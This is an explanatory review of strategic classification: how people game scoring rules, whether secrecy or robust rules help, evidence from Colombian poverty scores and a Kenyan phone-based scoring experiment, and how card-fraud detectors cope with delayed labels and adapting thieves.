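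In the earlier example of 101 applicants, one at each score from 0 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and the rest can buy up to ten points without becoming qualified. Suppose a similar group applies each year and the school begins with a cut-off of 50. Ten unqualified applicants buy their way up to exactly 50, where they join one qualified applicant. The school later sees that most people with a 50 did badly, and raises the cut-off to 51. The next year, nine unqualified and two qualified applicants end up at 51, so the school raises the cut-off to 52.

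This continues until the cut-off reaches 55. The school then finds five unqualified and six qualified applicants at the cut-off, and refusing all of them would cause more mistakes than accepting them. It stops raising the cut-off and goes on admitting five unqualified people a year. A cut-off of 60 would have led to no mistakes, but retraining never gets there, because the school compares rules on each year's data as if nobody would respond to the change.

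A school that started with a cut-off of 60 might not keep it either. All the qualified applicants with scores in the fifties would have paid to raise their scores to 60, so that year's records would contain nobody between 50 and 59. Every cut-off from 50 to 60 would fit those records perfectly, and a program that chose the middle one would let the five unqualified applicants back in.

Retraining therefore suits cases where people's reactions are mild and repeat themselves. People also need time to react before the engineer collects new data, and outcomes must arrive soon enough to learn from. Spammers who change tactics as soon as a filter changes meet none of these conditions.

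### Keeping the rule secret

A school might stop the chase by not announcing its cut-off. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when an institution does this while still using a rule designed to withstand gaming. They define the *price of opacity* as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

Here f is the institution's rule and f̂ is what applicants believe it to be. The first term is the institution's error rate when applicants act on that belief, and the second is its error rate when they know the rule. If the first is larger, the institution would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

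In the school example, the cut-off of 60 works because qualified applicants in the fifties know how many points to buy. Suppose the school hides the cut-off and everyone guesses 59. Applicants with scores from 49 to 58 pay to reach exactly 59, the applicant who already has a 59 pays nothing, and the school refuses them all. Ten of them are qualified, so the price of opacity is 10 mistakes in 101 decisions, or about 10 percent. If everyone guesses 65 instead, applicants with scores from 50 to 54 think admission is out of reach and don't try, so the school wrongly refuses those five.

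Ghalme and colleagues proved that small misunderstandings can grow in this way, because people who respond to a rule gather just at its edge, where a slight error changes the decision. When people act on an estimate of a hidden rule, the only decisions that differ from those under full disclosure are acceptances that become refusals. The price of opacity must therefore be positive if the share of people refused for this reason is more than twice the institution's error rate under full disclosure. Below that threshold, its sign depends on how many of those people deserved to be accepted.

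### The evidence from loan data

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another. They used six features that applicants might be able to change, such as the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries. The lender set its rule with an algorithm by Hardt and colleagues, which accounts for expected gaming when choosing a cut-off. Each simulated applicant estimated the rule from some past cases and the lender's decisions on them, then changed features accordingly.

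When applicants knew the rule, the lender was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier is on honest data (84 percent). Keeping the rule secret lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had only a few examples to learn from. The loss was still about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 examples, far more than most real borrowers could collect. When applicants had seen only a few examples, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under full disclosure.

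Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers could also let applicants learn the rule from the cases of their friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have been approved on her true record. But nearly all the people she could see had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features to suit it and was refused. Better-connected applicants tended to estimate the rule more accurately. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work on applicants who learn only from people similar to themselves, where unequal access to examples leads to unfair decisions between groups.

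The loan requests were real, but the responses were simulated. The answers treated as correct were Prosper's own credit grades, not records of who repaid, and the data covered only requests that had attracted enough funding. The experiment shows that secrecy can hurt a lender that has raised its threshold on the assumption that everyone knows it. A lender that hid its rule might choose a lower threshold.

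### When secrecy pays

If the school keeps the cut-off at 50, it does better by hiding it. Publishing the cut-off lets in ten unqualified applicants. If the school hides it and everyone guesses 49, the school makes no mistakes, because applicants who buy points stop at 49. The price of opacity is now minus 10 percent. Ghalme and colleagues also found an artificial population in which the price stayed well below zero however many examples people saw. They note that a naive hidden rule can sometimes work better for an institution than the best possible public rule.

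Secrecy is thus most useful when most of the people it confuses are those the institution wants to refuse. It makes more sense against people testing stolen cards than against borrowers trying to qualify for a mortgage. The hidden cut-off of 50 also saves qualified applicants the cost of coaching, which ten of them have to pay when the cut-off is a published 60.

Secrecy can fail without warning. If the hidden cut-off of 50 leaks, the ten unqualified applicants get in, and the school may take a year or more to notice. In Germany, campaigners asked people to donate their credit records to help reconstruct the secret formula of the credit agency SCHUFA. Ghalme and colleagues mention this project, along with the many websites that advise Americans on raising their credit scores. An institution that relies on secrecy must also guess what people believe about its rule. The next section describes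 a field experiment in Kenya that measured the loss from disclosing a rule, with real people and real money.

### Why improvement is a question about causes

Retraining and secrecy are both meant to counter changes in features, but some changes are welcome. A family that buys books is improving its child's prospects if the child reads them and learns, but it is gaming the admissions office if books predict success only because homes with many books tend to have parents who help with homework.

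The school's records fit both explanations. They show that children from homes with many books do better, but not what would happen if a family with few books acquired more. A feature is *causal* for an outcome if deliberately changing the feature changes the outcome. To find out whether the number of books is causal, the school could give books to families chosen at random and follow the children.

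Gaming can help an institution identify which features are causal, according to 2021 research by Bechavod and others that Ghalme and colleagues cite. If families buy books for show and their children do no better, the link between books and success will weaken in the next year's records, while the link with hours of study should survive.

### Rules that allow for real learning

Suppose half of the points that coaching adds to a score reflect real learning. An applicant who pays to go from 46 to 56 now has a true level of 51 and is qualified. With a cut-off of 50, the school admits everyone from 40 up, and the ten who started below 50 are still unqualified. With a cut-off of 60 it makes no mistakes, as before. It also makes no mistakes with a cut-off of 55, and it admits five more people, who became qualified by studying. The defensive cut-off of 60 is therefore stricter than it needs to be.

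Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, proved a related result for a model in which people who change their features get the same probability of success as people who had those features all along. With one feature, the best cut-off is at or above the naive cut-off, which ignores people's responses, and at or below the defensive cut-off, which treats every response as gaming. If the institution can't learn how outcomes depend on features, they recommend the defensive cut-off, because under their assumptions it does at least as well as the naive one.

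They compared classifiers on four sets of real records with simulated responses. On American income data, an ordinary classifier was wrong about 40.6 percent of people after they had responded, a defensive one about 19.5 percent, and one that allowed for improvement about 6.4 percent. Of the 2,640 people who responded to the classifier that allowed for improvement, 2,310 became qualified, compared with 1,330 of the 4,091 who responded to the ordinary one. But on another set, the defensive classifier was slightly better than the one that allowed for improvement. On law school records, the defensive classifier was wrong 30 percent of the time and the ordinary one only 5 percent, although both had been trained with extra weight on the rarer group.

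These improvements occurred only in a simulation. The researchers used the original records to estimate how likely people with given features were to succeed, then assumed that anyone who acquired those features would succeed as often. That assumption fails in the school example, where the method would count every book bought for the attic as progress. The researchers chose features whose higher values were correlated with better outcomes, but the correlation does not show that raising those values improves outcomes. They leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

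### Choosing between cheating and studying

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who choose between manipulating, improving and doing nothing. Improvement costs more than manipulation but tends to raise the score further, and the size of either gain is partly random. Each person weighs the cost of an action against how much it would raise their chance of acceptance.

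Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and the cut-off score is 60. Cheating subtracts 0.1 from the applicant's gain and adds between 0 and 10 points to the score. Studying subtracts 0.3 and adds between 5 and 15 points. Every amount within each range is equally likely. An applicant with a 59 has a 90 percent chance of getting in by cheating, for an expected net gain of 0.8. Studying makes admission certain but yields only 0.7, so this applicant cheats. For an applicant with a 52, cheating works 20 percent of the time and studying 70 percent, so studying is better, with an expected net gain of 0.4 compared with 0.1 for cheating. An applicant with a 45 does neither, because neither would bring a net gain.

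If the school raises the cut-off to 65, the applicant with a 59 needs six points. Cheating now yields 0.3 and studying 0.6, so this applicant studies. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that an institution that anticipates these choices sets stricter cut-offs purely for its own benefit, which also leads unqualified people to improve instead of cheat. It may still let qualified people with low scores manipulate their results, because it wants to accept them.

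Fairness rules can weaken the incentive to improve. Suppose the school must accept equal shares of two groups, one of which has lower scores because of past disadvantage. If it meets this rule by lowering that group's cut-off, cheating will be enough to get more of the group's members in. This can happen even if both groups now have the same access to study and coaching. In simulations based on American credit-score statistics, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found that an institution that anticipated people's responses could meet the same fairness requirement and keep the incentive to improve.

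The result depends on studying being more effective than cheating. If points count the same however they are earned, and cheating takes less effort, everyone who responds will cheat, and no single cut-off can change that. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) starts from this problem and considers a series of tests, each slightly harder and better rewarded than the last. Skill gained for one test carries over to the next, although some of it fades, whereas a faked score doesn't help on later tests.

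For example, suppose someone with a true level of 50 must reach 60 on three tests in a row. Faking a point takes 0.1 units of effort, gaining a real one takes 0.15, and a tenth of a person's true level fades between tests. Someone who cheats needs 1.0 units for the first test, 1.5 for the second and 1.95 for the third, because their true level falls further below 60 each time. Someone who studies needs 1.5 units for the first test, then 0.9 for each later test to regain what has faded. Cheating takes less effort for the first test, but over all three it takes 4.45 units, compared with 3.3 for studying.

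Huang and colleagues derive conditions on the series of tests under which people do better in the long run by never cheating than by never studying. They also show that a badly designed series lets completely unqualified people climb to very high levels. The incentive works on people who expect later tests and plan for them. Someone who needs one loan, or one certificate to get a visa, has no later test to study for and will still find it easier to cheat.

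## A field experiment in Kenya on gaming a phone-based score

To design a rule that withstands gaming, an institution needs to know how hard it is for people to change their data. In most of the work described so far, researchers made assumptions about this difficulty. Three researchers measured it in Nairobi by paying people random amounts to use their phones differently. They had good reason to expect gaming because people had already exploited real scoring rules on a large scale.

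### A poverty score that officials learned to lower

In the 1990s Colombia began a survey of poor households, asking about their homes, schooling, work and income. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself.

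Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that some local politicians initially exploited the timing of the interviews. Many people thought being interviewed was enough to get the insurance, and the number of interviews rose around local elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew until 2003. National household surveys, in which a low score brought no benefit, showed no such drop.

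In an earlier draft, Camacho and Conover (2010) searched the records for cheating by looking for families whose answers almost exactly matched those of others in the same municipality and month. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97 percent of whom had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31. The drop above 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using eligibility to win votes.

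*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) summarizes the 2011 article as finding that the manipulation was equivalent to about 7 percent of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

In models of strategic classification, applicants change their own features, and each change takes effort or money. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of Colombian families hiding assets, but the copied answers suggest manipulation by someone inside the municipality, who could lower thousands of scores with little more effort than typing. Measuring how hard it is for a family to hide a television would not have revealed this weakness.

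### Loans based on phone use

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps, known as digital credit. The lender's app collects data on how applicants use their phones, and a model turns the data into a credit score, which the lender uses instead of a formal credit history. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2018 estimate that 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital credit loan.

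They also cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a swindler who spent several months studying which loans one lender approved, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. The swindler worked out the lender's formula, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Ordinary customers adapt too. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the hope of a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account.

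### The app and the weekly challenges

Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making real loans, so they paid people according to what a model predicted about them. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they built an app called Smart Sensing and recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app recorded data such as when people called or texted, which apps they used and the battery level. The researchers turned these records into more than 1,000 features.

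Each Wednesday the app offered participants a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday. Those who accepted it and uploaded their data received their earnings by mobile money the next day. There were three kinds of week:

- In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment whatever they did, so the data showed how they normally used their phones.
- In weeks with a simple challenge, the app paid for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A shilling was worth about one US cent.
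- In weeks with a complex challenge, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for seeming intelligent or good with technology.

The researchers used the simple challenges to measure how hard it was to manipulate behaviour. They randomly chose which behaviour to reward and how much to pay for it. Most amounts were positive, but some were deductions. Because the amounts were random, differences in behaviour between people offered high and low amounts were probably responses to the money, not the result of better offers going to people who already texted a lot.

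In the complex challenges, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020, some participants faced a standard rule, fitted to ordinary behaviour, and others a robust rule, which accounted for gaming. The researchers also randomly decided who saw the rule. All participants knew the target and the maximum reward. Those shown the rule also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see what different numbers of calls and texts would earn. After seeing the rule for a target, participants never got a challenge with a secret rule for that target.

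### What it costs to change a behaviour

Björkegren and colleagues assumed that manipulation costs are quadratic, which means that each further change costs more than the last. If someone changes a behaviour by d units, the cost is

½ × c × d².

Here c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If the app pays b cents per unit, the best response is to change the behaviour by b/c units, because beyond that point the effort of another unit outweighs the payment for it. So c is the payment, in cents per unit, that leads a typical person to do one more unit in a week.

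The estimated c was 0.035 cents for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. If the app pays half a cent per action, a typical person will send about 14 more texts in the week but make only one more call. Texts are cheap to send, and people can't directly control how many calls they receive. Complicated measures were much harder to change. For the average length of a call, c was more than 3 million cents per second, which means people hardly responded.

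People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who rated their own technical skills as advanced found it 9 percent easier on average, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Most of this variation came from differences the researchers could not observe.

The data roughly supported the assumption of quadratic costs, because behaviour changed about in proportion to the price, although people seemed less responsive to deductions than to rewards. The estimates for some individual behaviours were imprecise. For example, participants sent about 25 more texts for each extra cent per text, with a standard error of 16. Together, the tests left little doubt that people changed the behaviours they were paid for.

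Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most estimates of these side effects were too imprecise to use, so the researchers set them to zero.

### Fitting a rule that expects a response

Suppose that the rule uses only one behaviour, and that it pays a person

α + βx,

where x is how often they do it, α is a fixed sum and β is the weight. The researchers want the payment to match a target y, for instance the person's income converted to a scale from 0 to 1,000 shillings. A standard method chooses α and β to make the average of

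(y − α − βx)²

as small as possible, where x comes from weeks when nobody had a reason to change. The robust method replaces x with the behaviour it expects once the rule is in use:

(y − α − β(x + γβ/c))².

The added term is the best response to a price of β. The number γ is 1 for a typical person and higher for people who find it easier to change their behaviour.

The researchers first estimated each person's normal behaviour from the control weeks. They then used the simple challenges to estimate c for each behaviour and how much γ varied between people. A computer searched for the rule with the lowest average error after everyone had made the expected response. Because they did not know each person's γ, the computer drew values at random from the estimated range. They limited every rule to three behaviours so that it would fit on a small phone screen.

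The formula also shows why some behaviours are given less weight. Gaming adds γβ²/c to a person's payment. If γ were the same for everyone, all payments would rise equally and the researchers could subtract the increase from α. But γ varies, so two people with the same income can get different payments because one is better at gaming. Doubling β doubles the useful signal from a behaviour but quadruples this distortion, which is also larger when c is low.

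The table gives the rules the researchers used to guess income. The weights are in cents per action.

| Behaviour in the week | Value of c | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | none |
| Text sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0.057 | none | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

In the control weeks, people with higher incomes tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. The robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters because texting is easy to change. It cuts the weight on calls, which are more than ten times harder to change, by only 13 percent. It ignores texts received and instead uses evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate. Based on estimates of how hard each behavior is to change, the standard weight on texts sent would lead a typical person to send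 11 fewer texts a week, and the robust weight only three fewer.

The method can raise the weight on behaviours that are easy to change, instead of reducing it, if the people an institution wants to find are also the best at gaming, because gaming then helps to identify them. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) includes a simulation in which this happens.

### Results with secret and disclosed rules

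People who did not know the rule often guessed wrong. When the app paid people to seem rich, participants who were not shown the rule made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule made more calls and sent fewer texts. None of these changes was large enough to rule out chance. Across all the targets, 75 percent of the estimated changes under disclosed rules went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 38.5 percent under secret rules.

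The next table shows the errors for all targets combined. Each figure is a root mean squared error, roughly the typical gap between what the app paid a person and what the researchers had wanted to pay, with large gaps counting for more.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the standard rules by 23 percent. The error of a disclosed robust rule was only 9.3 percent above that of a secret standard rule, so switching to robust rules removed 59 percent of the increase. Disclosed robust rules had 11 percent less error than disclosed standard ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the robust rule also did better, but each disclosed rule had fewer than 100 participant-weeks of data, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

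The 9.3 percent figure is what an institution would lose by replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one. If the institution already used a robust rule in secret, disclosing it would raise its error from $3.71 to $4.13, or about 11 percent.

These figures have changed between versions of the study. The 2020 draft put the loss from disclosure at about 23 percent for standard rules and 8 percent for robust ones. A later draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), gave 17 and 6 percent. The October 2025 paper gives 23 and 9.3 percent, and the appendix published by the American Economic Association, dated August 2026, repeats the error figures from which those percentages are calculated. The standard errors in the 2025 paper are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, about as large as the changes between drafts.

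One check in the appendix weakens the evidence that disclosing a rule makes it less accurate. Some participants had earlier been paid for one of the behaviours in the rule they later faced, so they might have learned how to change it. When the researchers excluded these people, the standard rules had an error of $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure appeared to help, though the figure for secret rules is imprecise (standard error $0.45). Disclosed robust rules still did better than disclosed standard ones, with an error of $4.11. The advantage of robust rules under disclosure is therefore better supported than any exact estimate of how much disclosure increases error.

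### How much the method adds

The researchers' model predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rules, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed standard rules it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to exploit, even when it misjudges how much people will exploit them. Precise measurements of how hard each behavior is to manipulate may therefore be unnecessary.

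The researchers also simulated a simpler defence, in which a designer drops the half of the behaviours that are easiest to change and then fits a rule in the standard way. For income, the predicted error with a disclosed rule was $3.88 for the standard method, $3.60 for the simpler defence and $3.59 for the robust method, so almost all the gain came from knowing which behaviours to avoid. For intelligence, the simpler defence did slightly worse than the standard method because it also discarded useful information, while the robust method did slightly better.

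Retraining did less well in another simulation based on the measured costs. The standard rule's error came close to the robust rule's after about four rounds, then began to rise. For predictions of intelligence, the error eventually exceeded its level before any retraining.

Running an experiment for months is expensive, so the researchers tried asking people instead. They described the payments to 171 people, including 13 experts, and asked how a typical Kenyan would respond. The answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behavior. A rule based on the answers would still have captured most of the predicted gain for income, but none for intelligence. One respondent pointed out that if the app paid more per second than a call cost, two friends could profit by leaving a line open all day.

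### People who misread the rule

People who can see a rule do not always respond to it well. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh showed 100 Americans a bar chart of the weight an AI system gave to each part of a college application. Participants had ten hours to divide among the parts on behalf of a relative. Each part gained 5 points an hour for the first four hours spent on it, 2.5 points an hour for the next four, and 1 point an hour after that.

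The chart was accurate and complete, but most participants found the best division of time only when the parts had similar weights. In that case, 21 of 27 found it with two parts and 14 of 25 with four. When the weights differed, 5 of 24 found it with two parts and 1 of 24 with four.

Most of the others spread their time too evenly. With two unequal parts, participants gave the more important one about two hours too few on average. With four, they gave the most important one about four hours too few, and 18 people spent time on the least important part, where any time was wasted. When two parts had equal weight, people tended to favour the one with the lower starting score.

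Such mistakes make people worse at gaming, but they don't always benefit the institution. Suppose a school's score is 70 percent test and 30 percent essay, with a cut-off of 60, and an applicant has 50 on both. The applicant has eight hours, each of which can add two points to either part. Spending all eight on the test raises the total to 61.2, but splitting them equally raises it only to 58. Splitting the hours helps the school if the applicant is unqualified, but if the applicant is qualified, the school loses someone it wanted.

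Ebrahimi and colleagues proved that either effect can be larger, depending on how many qualified people are rejected and how many unqualified people are accepted. In some cases, people's mistaken responses leave the institution worse off than perfect ones would, even when it knows about the mistakes and adjusts its rule.

The evidence that people misread weights in this kind of task is fairly strong, but participants were paid by the hour, so a poor answer didn't reduce their pay. In Nairobi, participants had money at stake and a calculator, and they still changed their behavior in the unrewarded direction about a quarter of the time. Some of that was probably ordinary week-to-week variation.

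### Limits of the Kenyan evidence

The stakes were low. Under the disclosed rules, people earned less than $4 a week on average, and the most they could earn was about $10, close to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. The swindler with the SIM cards made thousands of times more. People with more to gain would probably work harder and look for tricks that the simple challenges didn't test, such as the open phone line.

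The experiment also tested only simple rules, which were weighted sums of up to three behaviours. A flexible model with hundreds of features would be harder for people to understand, but it might contain more loopholes. Payment in the experiment rose steadily with each extra call, up to the maximum, so almost everyone had some reason to respond, whereas lenders usually approve or refuse, so only people near the cutoff have a reason to change their behaviour.

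Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been only about 1 percent less accurate than the best rule on unmanipulated data. Shrinking the weights loses little accuracy when the behaviours carry so little information. A lender whose model predicts repayment well would lose more by doing the same. The researchers note in the appendix that they chose targets partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed. The average benefit may therefore be smaller for other targets.

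All participants could travel to one centre in Nairobi, and the analysis includes only weeks in which they accepted the challenge and uploaded their data. Each challenge lasted a week, which gave them little time to learn. The targets were traits such as income, which a person can't change in a week by making more calls, so the experiment measured gaming, not improvement.

The researchers modelled each participant as acting alone. A group could share what its members learned, or have one person place calls on many phones, and each change would then take less effort. The Colombian records suggest how easy manipulation can become when one office handles thousands of families' answers.

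## Payment card fraud: detectors whose targets adapt

Unlike the volunteers in Nairobi, who agreed to let an app record how they changed their behaviour, people who use stolen cards don't help a bank study them. The bank has to build its detector mainly from the thefts it catches and from victims' complaints.

*FraudBench* (2026) cites the Nilson Report, a trade publication, which put worldwide losses to payment card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024. Fraud on British cards came to £594.9 million in 2025, or about 6 pence for every £100 spent, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, compiles these figures from its members' reports.

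### One payment, from the shop to the label

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy a £240 pair of headphones online. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe five layers of control for such a payment, based on their industrial partner's system. The first is the terminal, which for an online purchase queries the card company's server. Within milliseconds, the server checks that the card isn't blocked and that the purchase is within the balance and the spending limit.

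Blocking rules come next. Investigators write these by hand in the form "if this, then refuse". The real rules are secret, but a realistic one would refuse any online payment to an unsecured website. The rules have to work instantly and refuse very few honest customers, so they catch only blatant cases. The headphones come from an ordinary shop, so the card company authorises the payment.

The remaining layers examine payments that have already gone through. The system adds features computed from the card's history, such as the owner's average spending and the place of the last purchase. Scoring rules, also written by hand, then rate each payment. For example, a rule might give a score of 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after another on a different continent. A classifier trained on past payments estimates the probability of fraud from all the features, so it can detect combinations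 that no investigator has thought of. The payments with the highest scores become alerts.

An investigator follows up the alert by phoning the cardholder, who knows nothing about the headphones. The investigator labels the payment fraudulent, blocks the card, and checks and labels its other recent payments. The block comes too late to stop this purchase but prevents further ones with the card.

If the headphones purchase gets a slightly lower fraud score, the bank doesn't phone the cardholder. The cardholder may notice the £240 charge on a statement weeks later and dispute it with the bank. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study of Microsoft's online sales, describes the resulting refund, or chargeback, as one of the most common fraud labels in online commerce. If the cardholder never notices the charge, the bank records the payment as genuine after a set period, perhaps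 a month.

### What the training data leave out

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied two large sets of European online payments, in which 0.19 and 0.24 percent were fraudulent. Fraud this rare hampers training, because a model can label every payment honest and still be right more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers therefore trained each decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, on all the frauds but only a random selection of the honest payments. Each classifier combined 100 trees.

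The labels also arrive late. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the moment the bank blocked it. The bank blocked only 1 percent of the cards within an hour, 30 percent within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90 percent of the cards were used for at least one more payment within a day of the first fraud. A bank that retrains its model every night therefore lacks labels for most of that day's fraud.

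The labels that do arrive come from an unrepresentative selection of payments. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 attempted payments are fraudulent. The blocking rules refuse 40 of them, investigators find 50, customers dispute 80 and nobody notices the other 30. The 40 refused payments never enter the database used to train the classifier, and the 30 unnoticed ones enter it labelled "genuine". If those 30 share a new trick, retraining will teach the model to treat the trick as normal. A better detector that flagged all 30 would be scored as having made 30 false alarms.

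*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) gives an example of such apparent mistakes. A detector on an online platform had flagged 385 users whom nobody had labelled as fraudsters. The researchers picked 20 at random and looked them up about 15 months later. The platform had deactivated all 20 accounts, and the case notes pointed to payment fraud. The sample is small, but if even 14 percent of the 385 had been innocent, the chance of a result like this would have been only about 5 percent.

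Insurers have the same difficulty, because they discover fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a trade-off between investigating claims that resemble known fraud and investigating others to learn about new kinds. Banks mostly investigate payments that resemble known fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered asking investigators to check some payments just for the information, but concluded that investigators would ignore such requests, because each check would mean leaving a riskier payment unchecked.

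Some of these gaps distort a test more than others. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a measured error rate is merely out of date if the delay depends on neither the model's decisions nor the true label, but is biased if either one affects which labels arrive. In card fraud both do, because investigators choose whom to phone based on the model's alerts, and customers mostly dispute payments they did not make.

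### Customers' habits and thieves' tactics

A detector can become outdated because honest customers change their behaviour or because thieves do. The bank needs to know which group has changed, because only thieves will try to get round a correction.

Researchers often classify changes by whether they alter the chance of fraud among payments with the same features. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) uses "real drift" for changes that do and "virtual drift" for changes that don't, such as a different mix of payments. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) treats seasonal buying as a change in the mix and new fraud patterns as a change in the chance of fraud.

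In practice the test can't always show whether customers or thieves have changed their behavior. Suppose a bank sees 9,900 honest late-night purchases of electronics in a month and 100 fraudulent ones, a fraud share of 1 percent. In December the honest purchases double to 19,800 and the frauds stay at 100, which cuts the share to about 0.5 percent. The share would fall by the same amount if customers bought as before and half the thieves moved to other goods. Both changes count as real drift, although in the first case only the customers behaved differently.

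A bank can learn more by comparing honest payments with earlier honest payments, and frauds with earlier frauds. It can compare honest payments quickly, since they make up nearly all payments, but it has to wait for disputes before it can compare frauds. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) compared card payments day by day and found that the differences followed weekends and holidays, which suggests that customers' habits caused them. If frauds change soon after the bank moves a threshold, while honest purchases stay the same, the change more likely comes from thieves than from customers. Checking a random sample of payments, whatever their scores, would guard against mistaking a change in which payments are flagged for a change in the frauds themselves.

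British figures show signs of adaptation over a longer period. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes the fall to the spread of chip cards, and notes that criminals typically use counterfeit cards in countries that have not adopted chips. Most card losses now come from remote purchases made with stolen card details. Banks responded with one-time passcodes, and criminals now trick customers into revealing them.

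The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025. UK Finance interprets this as criminals targeting many more people to steal the same total, and says that passcodes and similar checks have reduced the loss per case. Customers' habits may also have contributed, since UK Finance attributes a similar fall in mobile banking partly to customers transferring smaller amounts.

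### What retraining and separate models gained

Banks usually respond to change with a sliding window. Each night, the bank retrains its model on the most recent days for which it has labels and drops the oldest day. Retraining can lag behind people who react to each new rule, as an earlier section explained. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used real card payments to measure how much it helps.

They replayed two periods of payments day by day, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after 15 days. The table gives the average number of defrauded cards among the 100 checked. In the last row, the model received the correct label for every recent payment immediately, which no bank could do.

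| What the model learned from | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels, trained once | 20 | 23 |
| Late labels, retrained daily | 24 | 24 |
| Late labels and investigators' findings together | 25 | 25 |
| Investigators' findings only | 35 | 36 |
| Separate models for each, averaged | 38 | 38 |
| All correct labels, without delay | 27 | 31 |

In the longer period, a model retrained daily on late labels found only one more fraudulent card in 100 than a model trained once. In the shorter period, it found four more. The large gain came from training a separate model on the investigators' findings. The 2014–15 data had about 185,000 payments a day, so the few that investigators had labelled made little difference when the researchers put everything into one training set. The system ranks payments by the average of the two models' fraud probabilities, so in effect a payment needs a high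 probability from both to reach the top 100.

The model trained only on investigators' findings was better at choosing the top 100 payments than the one trained with all the correct labels. Investigators check suspicious payments, so the model learns from their findings to tell frauds from honest payments that look like frauds, which is what choosing the top 100 requires. It is poor at ranking the other payments. In a version of the test with a seven-day delay, the probability that it scored a random fraud above a random honest payment was 0.87, compared with 0.96 for the model with all the labels.

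The researchers also tried a standard correction for biased samples, which gives more weight to the kinds of cases that the sample under-represents. With the correction, the share of alerted payments that were fraudulent fell from 73 to 68 percent in the 2014–15 data, although the corrected model also used a different kind of decision tree. The correction gave the least weight to the riskiest payments, which mattered most, because investigators see them most often.

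To test how the models handled sudden change, the researchers joined payments from months that were far apart. At the join, the share of checked cards that were defrauded fell by 12.5 percent for a model using only late labels and by 7.7 percent for the averaged pair of models. Customers' habits and thieves' tactics had both changed between those months, so the test can't separate their effects.

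More human review catches more fraud, but with diminishing returns. In the 2013–14 data, the averaged models found 40 percent of the defrauded cards they could have found with 100 checks a day. With 300 checks, the figure was 48 percent. Companies can use such estimates to decide whether more investigators would pay for themselves.

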